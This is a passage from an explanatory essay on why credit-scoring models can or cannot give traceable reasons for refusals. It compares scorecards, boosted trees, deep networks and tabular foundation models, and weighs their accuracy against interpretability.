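In his version of the weighted average, Siddiqi ranks shortfalls by their size as a percentage of the average points for each feature. These percentages depend on where zero lies, and many lenders spread the constant over the features to keep all points positive. Two lenders with identical models but different scales could therefore send the same person letters giving different reasons.

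### What named features make possible

Each feature on a scorecard can be traced to particular entries in a file. If the applicant disputes a mistyped credit limit, the lender can correct that one number without changing the model. With the correct limit of $15,000, her utilization is in the middle band, and her score rises 25.4 points to 518. She is still nine points short, and the lender can tell her that the late payment is now the only feature on which she loses points.

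Developers can also make sure that each feature counts in a sensible direction. Siddiqi shows a scorecard that gives 18 points to applicants aged 23 to 26, 14 to those aged 27 to 29, and 38 to those aged 30 to 35. He attributes such dips to correlation or a quirk of the sample, and says that developers normally correct them by hand. Dips are less likely when the input is WoE. Szepannek explains that the points then follow the default rates of the bands, so the developer has to check only one sign per feature.

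Named features also let a reviewer look for proxies, which are features that stand in for race, sex or another protected characteristic. In Siddiqi's example of a refused applicant, postal code is the second of three reasons. A reviewer can check whether postal code is a proxy and, if it is, have it removed. One way to check is to refit the model within a single group, such as applicants of one race. A feature that predicts default only because it stands in for race will lose its predictive power within that group.

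A feature's name is not enough to tell whether it stands in for a trait such as race, sex or age. Testing this also requires data that lenders often lack. Credit records don't contain race, so the Federal Reserve obtained it from the Social Security Administration for the people in its sample. In a model built from those records, no feature appeared to stand in for race or sex, but the average age of a person's accounts partly stood in for the person's own age.

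### Where hand-engineered features fall short

Features from the same credit file overlap heavily. Anyone who is 60 days late on a payment was 30 days late a month earlier, and many models count both. Turner and McBurnett (2019), in *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts*, simulated 5,000 borrowers with two highly correlated features that had equal true effects, and repeated the simulation five times. The estimated combined effect stayed fairly stable, but the split between the features varied widely. In one run a coefficient had the wrong sign, so a lender using that model would have told people to change their behavior in the wrong direction.

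Overlap between features distorts the ranking of reasons even if every sign is right. Suppose a refused applicant loses 15 points on each of three features that measure late payments, and 20 points on the age of her oldest account. The letter will list the age of the account first, although she lost 45 points in total for late payments. Turner and McBurnett, who work for the credit bureau Equifax, regard this as a general fault of reason codes. They remedy it by grouping related features into statistical factors, such as delinquency, and ranking the factors. That would put late payments first, but an applicant can't look up a statistical factor in her file and dispute it.

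A sum of points also leaves out interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. Sudjianto and Burakov observe that 85% utilization has the same WoE in a clean 15-year file as in a two-year file with recent missed payments. They propose a version of WoE that depends on the rest of the applicant's record. The traditional remedies are to build separate scorecards for different segments of borrowers or to add a combined feature by hand. Szepannek notes that finding the right combinations takes a lot of business experience.

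The bands hide a good deal of the analyst's judgment. After the correction to her limit, the woman's utilization is 30.7%. If she paid off a little over $100, she would drop below 30%, gain 21 points and get the loan. If the analyst had put the edge at 35%, the correction alone would probably have been enough. The letter would cite utilization either way, but it wouldn't reveal that the analyst's choice of a round number had decided the case.

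Bücker and colleagues documented such choices unusually well. In their data, the default rate did not fall steadily with time since the last delinquency. The competition for which FICO had released the data required a steady trend, so they merged two bands by hand. Their published scorecard still takes off 25 points for having balances on 12 or 13 revolving accounts, but only 9 points for 14 or more. Each of those bands holds about 1% of borrowers, so the difference may well be noise. A borrower with 13 such accounts could gain 16 points by running up a balance on another. A real advantage of the format is that anyone can find this problem by reading the table, though someone does have to check.

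A lender knows how loans turned out only for the people it approved, so developers estimate what the rejected applicants would have done and use those estimates in setting the points. In one method that Siddiqi describes, a preliminary scorecard puts 7,334 rejected applicants in a range where 10% of approved borrowers defaulted. The developer then picks 733 of the rejected applicants at random and labels them as bad. Siddiqi suggests adjusting such estimates until the rejected group looks at least two to four times as risky as the approved one. The final weights of evidence combine these labels with real outcomes, so a refusal may trace back partly to people who never had a loan.

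A feature can also have a name and a formula and still explain very little. FICO's list includes a reason about the number of finance company accounts relative to the length of a person's history with such companies. An applicant could recalculate that ratio, but she would have trouble working out what to do about it. The scorecard by Bücker and colleagues has a feature called "external risk estimate", worth from −11 to +14 points. This feature is a consolidated risk score from a credit bureau, so a lender that cited it would be telling the applicant that her score was low because another score was low. Sudjianto and Burakov left it out when they analyzed the same data.

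Finally, scorecards can grow too long to read. Turner and McBurnett explain that developers have traditionally limited overlap by dropping correlated features, which loses some accuracy, so developers are constantly tempted to keep more of them. The Equifax models that McBurnett and colleagues describe are constrained neural networks rather than scorecards, but one uses 30 features and another 56, which suggests how many developers would like to use. With five bands per feature, a scorecard of 56 features would have 280 point values. Each would be simple, but few people could keep them all in mind, and a refusal might result from small losses on dozens of features. If an applicant lost 100 points in all and no more than 8 on any one feature, a letter with four reasons would account for at most 32 of those points.

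## Why a deep network's features do not map onto human reasons

Even on a scorecard with 280 point values, each value belongs to one band of one named feature, but a deep network's weights don't belong to features in this way. Several things make the network's calculations hard to translate into reasons for a letter, and some of them remain even if the network uses the same named features as the scorecard.

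### A different formula in each region

A small network might have 20 named features as inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units each, and one output, the log-odds of default. Each unit in the first hidden layer has 20 weights and a constant, so that layer has 64 × 21 = 1,344 parameters. Each unit in the second has 64 weights and a constant, so that layer has 64 × 65 = 4,160. The output has 64 weights and a constant, which adds 65. The total is 5,569 parameters, compared with 21 for a logistic regression on the same features.

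The share of the credit limit in use feeds into all 64 units of the first layer, and each of those feeds into all 64 units of the second, so this feature can affect the output along 4,096 paths. Only the first weight on each path is specific to this feature, because the other 19 features share the other two. The effect along a path is the product of its three weights, provided that both units are on. A unit is off when its weighted sum is negative, because the usual non-linear function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), then outputs zero.

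As long as the same units stay on, the whole network is equivalent to one linear formula. When a change in the inputs switches a unit on or off, a different formula applies. Mathematicians call such a function piecewise linear. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, give the exact coefficients for each region of the input space. With two hidden layers they are

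coefficients = w × D₂ × W₁ × D₁ × W₀

Here W₀ and W₁ are the tables of weights into the two hidden layers, and w is the row of output weights. D₁ and D₂ mark each unit that is on with a 1 and each unit that is off with a 0.

An invented network with only two hidden units already has two formulas. Let u be the share of the limit in use and n the number of accounts opened in the past year:

A = max(0, n + 4u − 2)

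B = max(0, n)

log-odds of default = −2 + A − 0.5 × B

The log-odds are −2 − 0.5n when A is off and −4 + 4u + 0.5n when A is on. The coefficient of u is therefore 0 for some applicants and 4 for others.

Larger networks have far more regions. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 units on the FICO home equity data that Bücker and colleagues had used for their scorecard. The training set contained about 7,900 applicants, and the network applied 7,423 different formulas to them, so most applicants had a formula that applied to no one else in the set.

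A lender could take a refused applicant's reasons from the exact formula for her, but that formula describes only small changes to her inputs. In the two-unit network, someone who uses 20% of her limit and has opened no accounts has a coefficient of 0 for utilization, yet her log-odds would rise by 1.6 if she used 90%. A lender writing a refusal letter compares the applicant with people who may well be in other regions, where her formula doesn't apply. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses only the units along chosen paths instead of all the units that are on. In one of its examples, one path accounts for a positive classification and another for the opposite.

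### Effects that reverse

The coefficient of n in the two-unit network is −0.5 in one region and +0.5 in the other. Opening an account lowers the estimated risk of someone who uses 10% of her limit from 12% to 8%, but raises that of someone who uses 90% from 40% to 52%. This pattern could make sense, since a new account may show that another lender trusted the first person, while it may show that the second is running out of credit.

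In home loan data from Wells Fargo, Sudjianto and colleagues found that a longer prediction horizon (how far ahead the model was forecasting) lowered the estimated risk for borrowers with poor credit and raised it for borrowers with good credit. They considered this reversal consistent with credit theory.

People can understand an effect that depends on one other feature, but 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and nobody decided which of these combinations the network would use. Averages can also hide an interaction completely. If half the applicants were in each region of the two-unit network, the average coefficient of n would be zero, and new accounts would appear to make no difference in a summary of the model.

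### Features that share units

A network would be much easier to explain if each hidden unit, or neuron, measured one recognizable thing. Some neurons do, such as those in image networks that respond to curves. Others are polysemantic, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines as responding to many unrelated features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

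The explanation in "Toy Models of Superposition" is that a network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The paper demonstrates this with a very small network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

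Neighboring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction. If only F1 is present, with a value of 1, the reading for each neighboring feature is cos 72° ≈ 0.31, even though those features are absent. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. The table shows the readings before the final ReLU, which turns negative values into zero.

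| Features present | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| F1 and F3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

In the first row, the network can remove the false readings of 0.31 by subtracting a small constant. The second row is worse because F2 is absent but has a higher reading than the two features that are present. If F2 stood for gambling payments, anyone who relied on these readings would wrongly conclude that the applicant gambled. Such errors have little effect on the network's overall accuracy because two features are rarely present together, but they still affect an applicant who has both.

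Superposition can store far more features as the number of dimensions grows, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions increases exponentially. A space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 directions at exact right angles to each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that rare features are natural candidates for sharing directions, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. If credit networks follow this pattern, a common signal such as a recent missed payment may be fairly easy to isolate, but the rare circumstances behind an unusual refusal would be harder to identify.

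How far the toy model applies to real networks is unsettled, and Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear". Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, pointed out that the original experiments used unlimited data, so they did not cover networks that overfit a limited training set. The pentagon also depends on how researchers score the reconstruction. In *alternative models of superposition*, a blog post based on about 30 hours of work, a score that counted only the features present led the network to pack dozens of features into two dimensions. The evidence that individual neurons often lack a single meaning is stronger than the evidence for why, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still describes superposition as a hypothesis for large language models because polysemantic neurons could have other causes.

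Even without superposition, the individual numbers in a learned representation may have no special meaning. If the next layer uses these numbers only in weighted sums, an engineer can rotate the whole representation, adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, and get exactly the same predictions from different numbers. Researchers therefore use tools such as sparse autoencoders to look for meaningful directions in the representation. Even a cleanly isolated direction may have no name, because a network can find a useful pattern that people have never described.

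### Inputs that carry no reason by themselves

The inputs discussed so far have all had names, but networks like Nubank's also process raw transactions. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) describes the same shift away from hand-designed statistics in models of payment risk.

The codes that Nubank's network reads for each purchase include one for the weekday. Suppose an explanation method correctly found that the code for "Tuesday" in one purchase had contributed most to a refusal. That would not be a reason the applicant could understand or dispute. Neither would one pixel in a photograph, or the word "the" in a letter.

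Better reasons would come from the longer patterns that Braithwaite and colleagues mention, such as payment behavior before due dates, seasonal changes in spending and gradual financial stress, which may take months to become visible. In one of their experiments, the network's input was 1,024 codes per customer, or about 81 transactions. None of those codes stands for gradual financial stress, so if the network detects it, it does so in its learned representation, where the difficulties of composition, interaction and overlap described above apply.

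Revolut's *PRAGMA* uses an even wider range of records, which Braithwaite and colleagues say includes app activity, trading and communications. The wider the range, the less likely it is that anyone has listed the possible reasons before training, as a scorecard developer has to do.

### Equally accurate networks with different reasons

Suppose that almost everyone who paid a card bill late in the past year was also charged a late fee. One network learns to use the late payment and another learns to use the fee. They are equally accurate, and both reject the same woman's application. She would get a different explanation in the rejection letter depending on which network the lender used, and either explanation would correctly describe that network. If her bank had waived the fee, the second network might have approved her.

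D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. The set of models within a small tolerance of the best one is known as the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In symbols, it contains every model f for which

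error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

The model a lender gets from the set can depend on chance. Training normally starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury in hospital patients, using five seeds for each of three designs. The networks' scores on the main accuracy measure ranged only from 34.59 to 36.61. Doctors would want to know whether such a model relies on the patient's physiology or on hospital routine, such as the time of day when staff order blood tests, but the researchers concluded that underspecification makes the answer ambiguous.

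They also compared 20 language models that differed only in the seed for the last stage of training. Only some treated "man" and "nurse" as conflicting descriptions. A lender's test for reliance on sex or race therefore applies only to the trained network it was run on, and the lender has to repeat it after retraining, even if neither the data nor the design has changed.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. They compared networks that gave the same answer for the same input, using four methods that rank parts of the input by importance. The top-ranked parts often differed between networks of similar accuracy. On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally caused the most disagreement. They caution that different rankings do not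 prove that the networks work differently inside.

Some of the disagreement may come from the explanation method, which can have its own random seed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separated the effect of this seed from that of the model's training seed for SHAP, a popular method of dividing a model's output among its features. Changing the model's seed generally changed the explanations more on a small German credit dataset, while changing the explainer's seed had the greater effect on a larger credit dataset. Randomness in training may therefore affect explanations less for large lenders than for small ones, though two datasets are weak evidence.

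The decisions themselves can also vary between equally good models. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) cites a study of three tabular datasets in which risk scores differed by more than 10% across such models for at least 82% of cases. It adds that a bank may struggle to justify refusing someone whom an equally accurate model would have approved. According to *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite, and adding more requirements during model selection does not eliminate it in deep learning. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) proposes combining several networks to make explanations more stable, but the lender then has several networks to trace instead of one.

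A stated reason can still be true under multiplicity, because Regulation B requires the factors that the lender actually scored, and those are a matter of fact for the network that made the decision. But multiplicity makes the reason less useful as advice. A woman who spends a year correcting the factor in her letter may find that the retrained network uses a different one. Turner and McBurnett's simulations showed a milder version of this problem in regression models, where an analyst can at least see the coefficients of both features and choose which to keep.

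### Secrecy and size

None of these causes involves secrecy. A lender may refuse to publish its scorecard, but its own staff can trace every decision, and a court could order it to hand over the table of points. If the court ordered it to hand over the small network instead, the judge would receive 5,569 numbers and learn little from them about the reasons for a decision.

*AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, shows how little access to a network's parameters can help in understanding it. Anyone can download the networks, which have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks. The largest that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They have also put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers and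 is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden units compute, but most of the other 11 have denser connections.

ARC's very strict standard requires deducing an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights, rather than running the network on examples. An applicant needs much less, because she wants the reasons for only one decision. Still, people may be unable to fully explain how a network works even when it is entirely public and smaller than many spreadsheets.

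Size alone is not the cause either. It matters in a network because so many of the parameters affect every decision at once. A scorecard with separate points for each of 40,000 postal codes would have more parameters than the 5,569-parameter network, and might well be unfair, but each refusal would involve only one of those values.

### Tree ensembles and small networks

Many lenders already use boosted ensembles of hundreds of trees, which raises the question of whether a neural network is any harder to explain. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied how much computation an exact explanation requires. One such explanation is the smallest set of features that would have to change to reverse a decision. A computer can find this set efficiently for a single decision tree. For a large ensemble of trees, the problem is intractable in the worst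 case, assuming that P ≠ NP, a widely believed but unproven conjecture in computer science. Under the same assumption, it is also intractable in the worst case for just one neural network.

With a small, fixed number of trees, four of the five kinds of explanation studied become tractable again. The computing time grows roughly as the number of leaves per tree raised to the power of the number of trees. Three trees with 16 leaves each have 4,096 combinations of leaves, which a computer can check easily. For 500 such trees, the number of combinations has more than 600 digits. By this measure, explaining a typical credit model built from boosted trees is intractable, as it is for neural networks.

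The parts of a decision tree are easier to name than those of a deep network. If the inputs have names, every step in the tree refers to something a person could look up. Boosted trees have complicated interactions, and equally accurate ensembles can use different features, but they have no learned representation in which unnamed features overlap. A network that takes 20 named features is closer to boosted trees in this respect than to a network that reads raw transactions. The choice of inputs may matter as much for tracing the reasons for a decision as the choice between trees and networks.

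Small networks can be readable. For the Wells Fargo data, Sudjianto and colleagues used a network with 55 features and two hidden layers of five units each. It had 62 regions, and they merged similar neighboring ones until three remained, each with a newly fitted linear formula. One formula covered 85% of the borrowers. The merged model was slightly more accurate than the network, with a test AUC of 0.839 against 0.832. With the FICO data, merging left a single formula, an ordinary logistic regression. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) likewise found that grouping regions could preserve accuracy, so a count of regions can exaggerate how complicated a network is.

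The Wells Fargo network has about 316 parameters, not many fewer than the 432-parameter network that ARC could not fully explain. ARC's network applies its hidden layer ten times, and the number of regions to check can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so depth probably accounts for much of the difference in how easily the two networks can be explained. Developers can also constrain a network during training to keep its features separate.

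However, Sudjianto and colleagues refitted the coefficients when merging, so the three formulas are a new model and do not exactly describe the original network. If a lender kept making decisions with the network but took its reasons from the formulas, its letters could give some applicants the wrong reasons. It could avoid this by using the formulas to make the decisions too, which would not have reduced accuracy on these two datasets.

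## How much accuracy traceable features cost

On those two datasets, a human-readable model predicted as well as the network it came from. Rudin argues that this is normal for structured data, meaning tables whose columns are meaningful measurements, such as debt or age. After ordinary preprocessing, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better on such data than logistic regression or a short list of rules. Rudin therefore calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict.

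### Why there might be no trade-off

In 2016 DARPA, the US defense research agency, published a diagram in which models become less accurate as they become easier to explain. Rudin points out that the diagram contains no data and that its axes have no units. Comparing a decision tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 could produce such a curve, but the comparison would be unfair to interpretable models.

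There may be no trade-off between accuracy and readability. The set of models with nearly equal accuracy, called the Rashomon set, is often large, so it probably includes a readable one. Rudin offers this as a theory, not an established result. A project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s, also suggests there may be no trade-off. On a fixed version of the data, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance much more by reading its results, correcting the data and trying again, and its most accurate models used only a few meaningful features.

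COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced three rules that use only age, sex and past offenses. Rudin reports that these rules and COMPAS had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. This comparison is limited evidence because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, but Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning methods predicted rearrest about as well as interpretable ones.

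The argument depends heavily on the columns being meaningful. In a credit table, someone has already turned payment records into features, and a comparison that starts from the table cannot measure what information that person lost. Finding a readable model can also be computationally hard, as Rudin acknowledges, so one may exist that nobody can find. A difference in accuracy too small for a study to detect may still be worth a lot to a lender with millions of customers.

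A lender that wants traceable features might give up interactions by using a scorecard instead of boosted trees. It might give up deep networks but keep the same inputs, or give up raw data and use only quantities that people have defined. How much accuracy it loses depends heavily on which of these it chooses.

### What a hundredth of AUC is worth

Suppose 100,000 people each apply for an $8,000 loan, and 10,000 of them would default. The lender approves the 70,000 with the lowest estimated risk. If the scores of good and bad borrowers follow two bell curves of equal width, then

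AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Here d is the distance between the centers of the curves in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An AUC of 0.80 means the centers are 1.19 standard deviations apart, and an AUC of 0.81 means they are 1.24 apart. The table gives the results for both models.

| | AUC 0.80 | AUC 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults among the 70,000 loans | 2,973 | 2,816 |
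| Good borrowers approved | 67,027 | 67,184 |
| Good borrowers approved if the lender accepts 2,973 defaults | 67,027 | 68,485 |

With the better model, the lender replaces 157 borrowers who would default with 157 who would repay. If it loses $5,000 on each default and earns $600 on each repaid loan, it gains about $880,000. It could instead approve 1,458 more people with the same number of defaults.

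A lender with 5,000 applicants would gain about $44,000, not enough to pay one engineer, while a lender with 10 million would gain $88 million. The gain also depends on where the better model improves the ranking. AUC averages over every cutoff, so a model could raise its AUC by 0.01 by more accurately sorting the safest applicants, all of whom the lender would approve anyway.

Rudin has proposed that organizations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Such a rule would let outsiders do this calculation for a particular lender.

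### The FICO challenge

Rudin's main example from credit is FICO's 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. Entrants had to predict which borrowers would default, using 23 features for each borrower. About half of the borrowers had defaulted. Bücker and colleagues used the same home equity data for their scorecard. According to Rudin, entrants were told to build a black box and then explain it, but FICO described the task as combining high accuracy with explainability when it announced the winners.

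*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes the interpretable model that a team from Duke University, including Rudin, submitted instead. The team sorted the features into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history. A small scorecard for each group estimates the risk of default from that group alone, and a second formula combines the ten estimates. The model resembles a network with ten hidden units, except that each feature feeds into only one unit, so each unit corresponds to a named group. Constraints on the weights ensure, for example, that a longer credit history never raises the estimated risk.

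The Duke model had an AUC of about 0.80. The team compared it with logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and networks of up to eight layers. All the models performed about equally well with the same banded features, and all did worse with the original numbers. One likely reason is that FICO had coded missing information as −7, −8 or −9, which a model can treat as very low values.

A model can still be too simple. A team from IBM, also among the winners, used a few yes-or-no rules. The Duke team found that these rules had a lower AUC than its own model and objected that they ignored most of an applicant's credit history. FICO rewarded explanations that a data scientist found useful and quick to read, so a high place in the contest did not prove that a model was accurate.

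The results support Rudin, but the dataset was small. With 10,000 people, half of whom default, chance can easily move a measured AUC of 0.80 by 0.009 in either direction. Testing the models on the same people cancels much of this noise, but a gap of 0.003, worth about $260,000 to the lender in the example, could still go unnoticed. The features also came ready-made. One was itself a consolidated risk score, so earlier modelers had already done much of the work.

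### Giving up interactions

Boosted trees can use the same named features as a scorecard, but they also combine them. *Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (Gunnarsson, vanden Broucke and colleagues, 2021) compared ten models on ten credit datasets of 690 to 150,000 cases each. It ranked the models on four measures and averaged the ranks. XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, came first with an average rank of 2.5, and logistic regression averaged 3.9.

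Ranks do not show how large a difference is, so the study also estimated the probability that the difference matters in practice. There was a 58% probability that XGBoost's AUC was more than 0.01 higher than logistic regression's, and a 40% probability that the two were within 0.01 of each other. Logistic regression had almost no chance of being better by more than 0.01. On a measure of profit, the probability that the models were practically equivalent rose to 66%.

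The researchers treated two models as equally profitable if their profits differed by less than 0.1% of the total loan amount. For 100,000 applications of $8,000 each, that threshold is $800,000, nearly the value of the 0.01 gap in the example. A large lender might not consider such models equivalent.

However, the study by Gunnarsson and colleagues probably overstates how much accuracy a scorecard loses. They converted only the non-numeric features to weights of evidence and left the numeric ones unchanged. Their logistic regression could therefore fit only a straight line to effects such as that of utilization, whereas a scorecard's bands could have followed the curve. On one dataset, trees and a neural network did considerably better than logistic regression, perhaps because of curved effects or interactions. The researchers suggest using a black-box model to find such effects and then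 adding them to a readable model.

### Giving up deep networks

In the same study, a network with one hidden layer had an average rank of 3.1, but one with five hidden layers had 5.1. Gunnarsson and colleagues concluded that deep learning did not seem appropriate for credit scoring. They suspected that most credit datasets were too small for it. Schmitt (2022), in *Deep Learning vs. Gradient Boosting*, also found that boosted trees tended to do better on three credit datasets. The same year, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux published a benchmark under the title *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*

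That finding no longer holds in general. In *TabArena* (2025), Erickson, Purucker and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept the 51 that represented real predictive tasks and met their other standards. Of the 47 datasets in the 2022 benchmark, 12 passed. CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, came first when they tuned each model in the usual way. But when they averaged many differently tuned versions of each model, the best neural networks matched or beat the trees.

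Tabular foundation models have since moved ahead of trees. A developer trains such a model once, on a very large number of tables. A user then gives it a table of past cases with known outcomes, along with a new case, and it returns a prediction without further training. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) ranked above tuned trees on TabArena. *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn et al., 2026) describes its successor, which learned entirely from synthetic tables. Grinsztajn was also the first author of the 2022 paper on the advantage of trees.

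Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces TabArena scores from June 2026 for 36 small datasets. The scores are Elo ratings, the system used in chess. One model beats another by being more accurate on a dataset, and a model with a 400-point lead should win ten times for every loss.

| Model | Type | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 1642 |
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 1575 |
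| RealMLP | Neural network | 1483 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1389 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1362 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1324 |

TabPFN-3's 253-point lead over LightGBM means it should win on about 81% of datasets. According to Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, the leading foundation models win about 83% of the time on a different benchmark of 189 classification tasks.

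A lender also needs to know how much they win by, and Elo counts a win by 0.001 the same as a win by 0.05. The industry analyst AIMultiple reports average AUCs for tables that mix numbers and categories. On tables with 1,001 to 10,000 rows, a foundation model called LimiX-2 scored 0.855 and CatBoost 0.834. On larger ones, the best foundation models scored 0.892 and LightGBM 0.876. If credit data showed similar gaps, they would be worth more than $1 million to the lender in the example.

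Evidence from credit itself is thinner. Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN, quotes the lender Affirm as finding that TabPFN-3 can beat tuned boosted trees "with the right configuration". Credit models also must predict the future from the past, whereas TabArena randomly splits its cases into training and test sets. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested three open foundation models on 142 datasets, some of them split by date. The foundation models remained competitive on those with up to 100,000 rows, but trees and conventional networks did better on larger datasets. On tables with up to a million rows and 200 features, TabPFN-3, which was not among the three, beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours. Nubank trained its credit model on 203 million rows with 291 features, well beyond that range.

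These benchmarks also leave out some of the benefit of hand-engineered features. Erickson and colleagues used each dataset as they found it and warn that further feature engineering could change the ranking. A lender that compared a foundation model with its own carefully developed scorecard might find a smaller gap.

A foundation model makes tracing harder even when every column has a name. Its weights were learned from other tables, and its estimate for one applicant depends on all the past borrowers in the table it receives. Tracing the estimate back would lead to thousands of other people's records as well as the applicant's own.

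### Giving up raw data

Nubank's experiments separate the benefit of a deep network from the benefit of raw data. The baseline was the bank's earlier boosted-tree model, built with LightGBM. When Braithwaite and colleagues gave that model's features to a neural network, AUC rose by only 0.08% in relative terms. The gain over the baseline was 0.97% when they gave LightGBM the transformer's output along with those features, and 1.25% when they trained the transformer together with the tabular network.

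If the lender in the example started from an AUC of 0.80, the network alone would be worth about $56,000 to it, and the full system about $880,000. Nearly all of the gain came from giving the model the transactions themselves. The bank had no new source of data, so the hand-engineered features must have left out useful information. Braithwaite and colleagues mention the text of transaction descriptions, which developers often discard because it is hard to turn into categories.

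The test data came from a different period than the training data, and the advantage persisted over a further six months. The same method improved AUC by 1.81% for credit default in a second market and by 2.23% for a separate lending task. Braithwaite and colleagues say the main gain was three times that of a typical successful update, and earlier updates had relied on new data. They did not report results for a scorecard, which would probably have done worse than the boosted trees. It is also unclear how much of the gap better hand-engineered features could have closed.

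The gap can be far larger when a model has little data besides transactions. *Self-Attention Mechanism in Multimodal Context for Banking Transaction Flow* (2024) reports a test that left out account balances and personal details. Boosted trees with engineered features had an AUC of 0.738, and a transformer reading the transactions had 0.844. A simpler deep network had only 0.684, so raw data was not enough without a suitable design.

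Hand-engineered features fell furthest behind neural networks in images and text. Telling a Samoyed from a wolf depends on how pixels are arranged, and engineers could describe only a few of the possible arrangements by hand. Context matters for words too, since "late" indicates opposite things about a borrower in "paid late" and "never late". With enough examples, networks learn far more of these patterns than anyone could write down.

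Rudin accepts that deep learning has a major advantage in computer vision and that the choice of algorithm matters much more for pixels and sound files than for tables. The argument against a trade-off is therefore weakest for raw transactions, which look like a table but have to be read in sequence, like text.

### Labor, and the mistakes it reveals

Hand-engineered features also take time, because someone has to think of each one, define it, and check that it keeps its meaning when the bank's systems change. FICO's researchers found that the biggest benefit of machine learning in credit scoring was how efficiently it produced highly predictive models, though these models were also more opaque. They recommend using machine learning to help experts build scorecards faster. FICO's business is selling credit scores that experts build, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Gunnarsson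 and colleagues make a similar suggestion.

Networks also take more work and computing. Nubank's network scores its customers every day, which takes about five hours on 60 powerful processors. Gunnarsson and colleagues considered 2,016 combinations of settings to tune a network with five hidden layers. They considered 108 for XGBoost, and logistic regression needed no tuning.

Building a simple model can also be slow. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by adding and removing features and rounding the points. Algorithms can now find the best such system in minutes if the number of features is moderate. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin thinks the consequences of a flawed model outweigh the extra effort of building a simple one.

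Some of this effort is worthwhile because people find mistakes when they read a model. In the New York project, people who read the results found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced. In medicine, people reading models have also found dangerous patterns, such as rating pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk.

Such mistakes can go unnoticed in a network with excellent test results. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that relied partly on the word "portable", which marked images from a particular type of machine. Its accuracy could fall sharply at a hospital with different equipment. A benchmark would not reveal the problem if its test images came from the same hospitals as the training images. A lender or hospital that chooses a readable model may therefore give up less accuracy than it seems to.

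Long lists of inputs also leave more room for clerical errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 factors has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, while a form with three factors has a 3% chance. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes decided whether a defendant got bail. Lenders make fewer of these errors because they calculate most of their features by software, but the software copies any error in a credit file into every feature that depends on it.

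## How attribution methods divide a score among features

A lender that uses boosted trees or a neural network must still give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, but its model has no table of points to take them from. An attribution method instead divides the model's output, or the difference between two outputs, among the input features. Software can then rank the features much as it ranks the points lost on a scorecard.

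The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. The invented two-unit network is small enough to apply all three by hand. Its log-odds of default are −2 + A − 0.5n, where A = max(0, n + 4u − 2), u is the share of the credit limit in use and n is the number of accounts opened in the past year.

Suppose a refused applicant uses 90% of her limit and has opened one account, while an approved applicant uses 10% and has opened none. The table shows the network's output for both applicants and for the two combinations that take one feature from each.

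| Share of limit in use | New accounts | Log-odds of default | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
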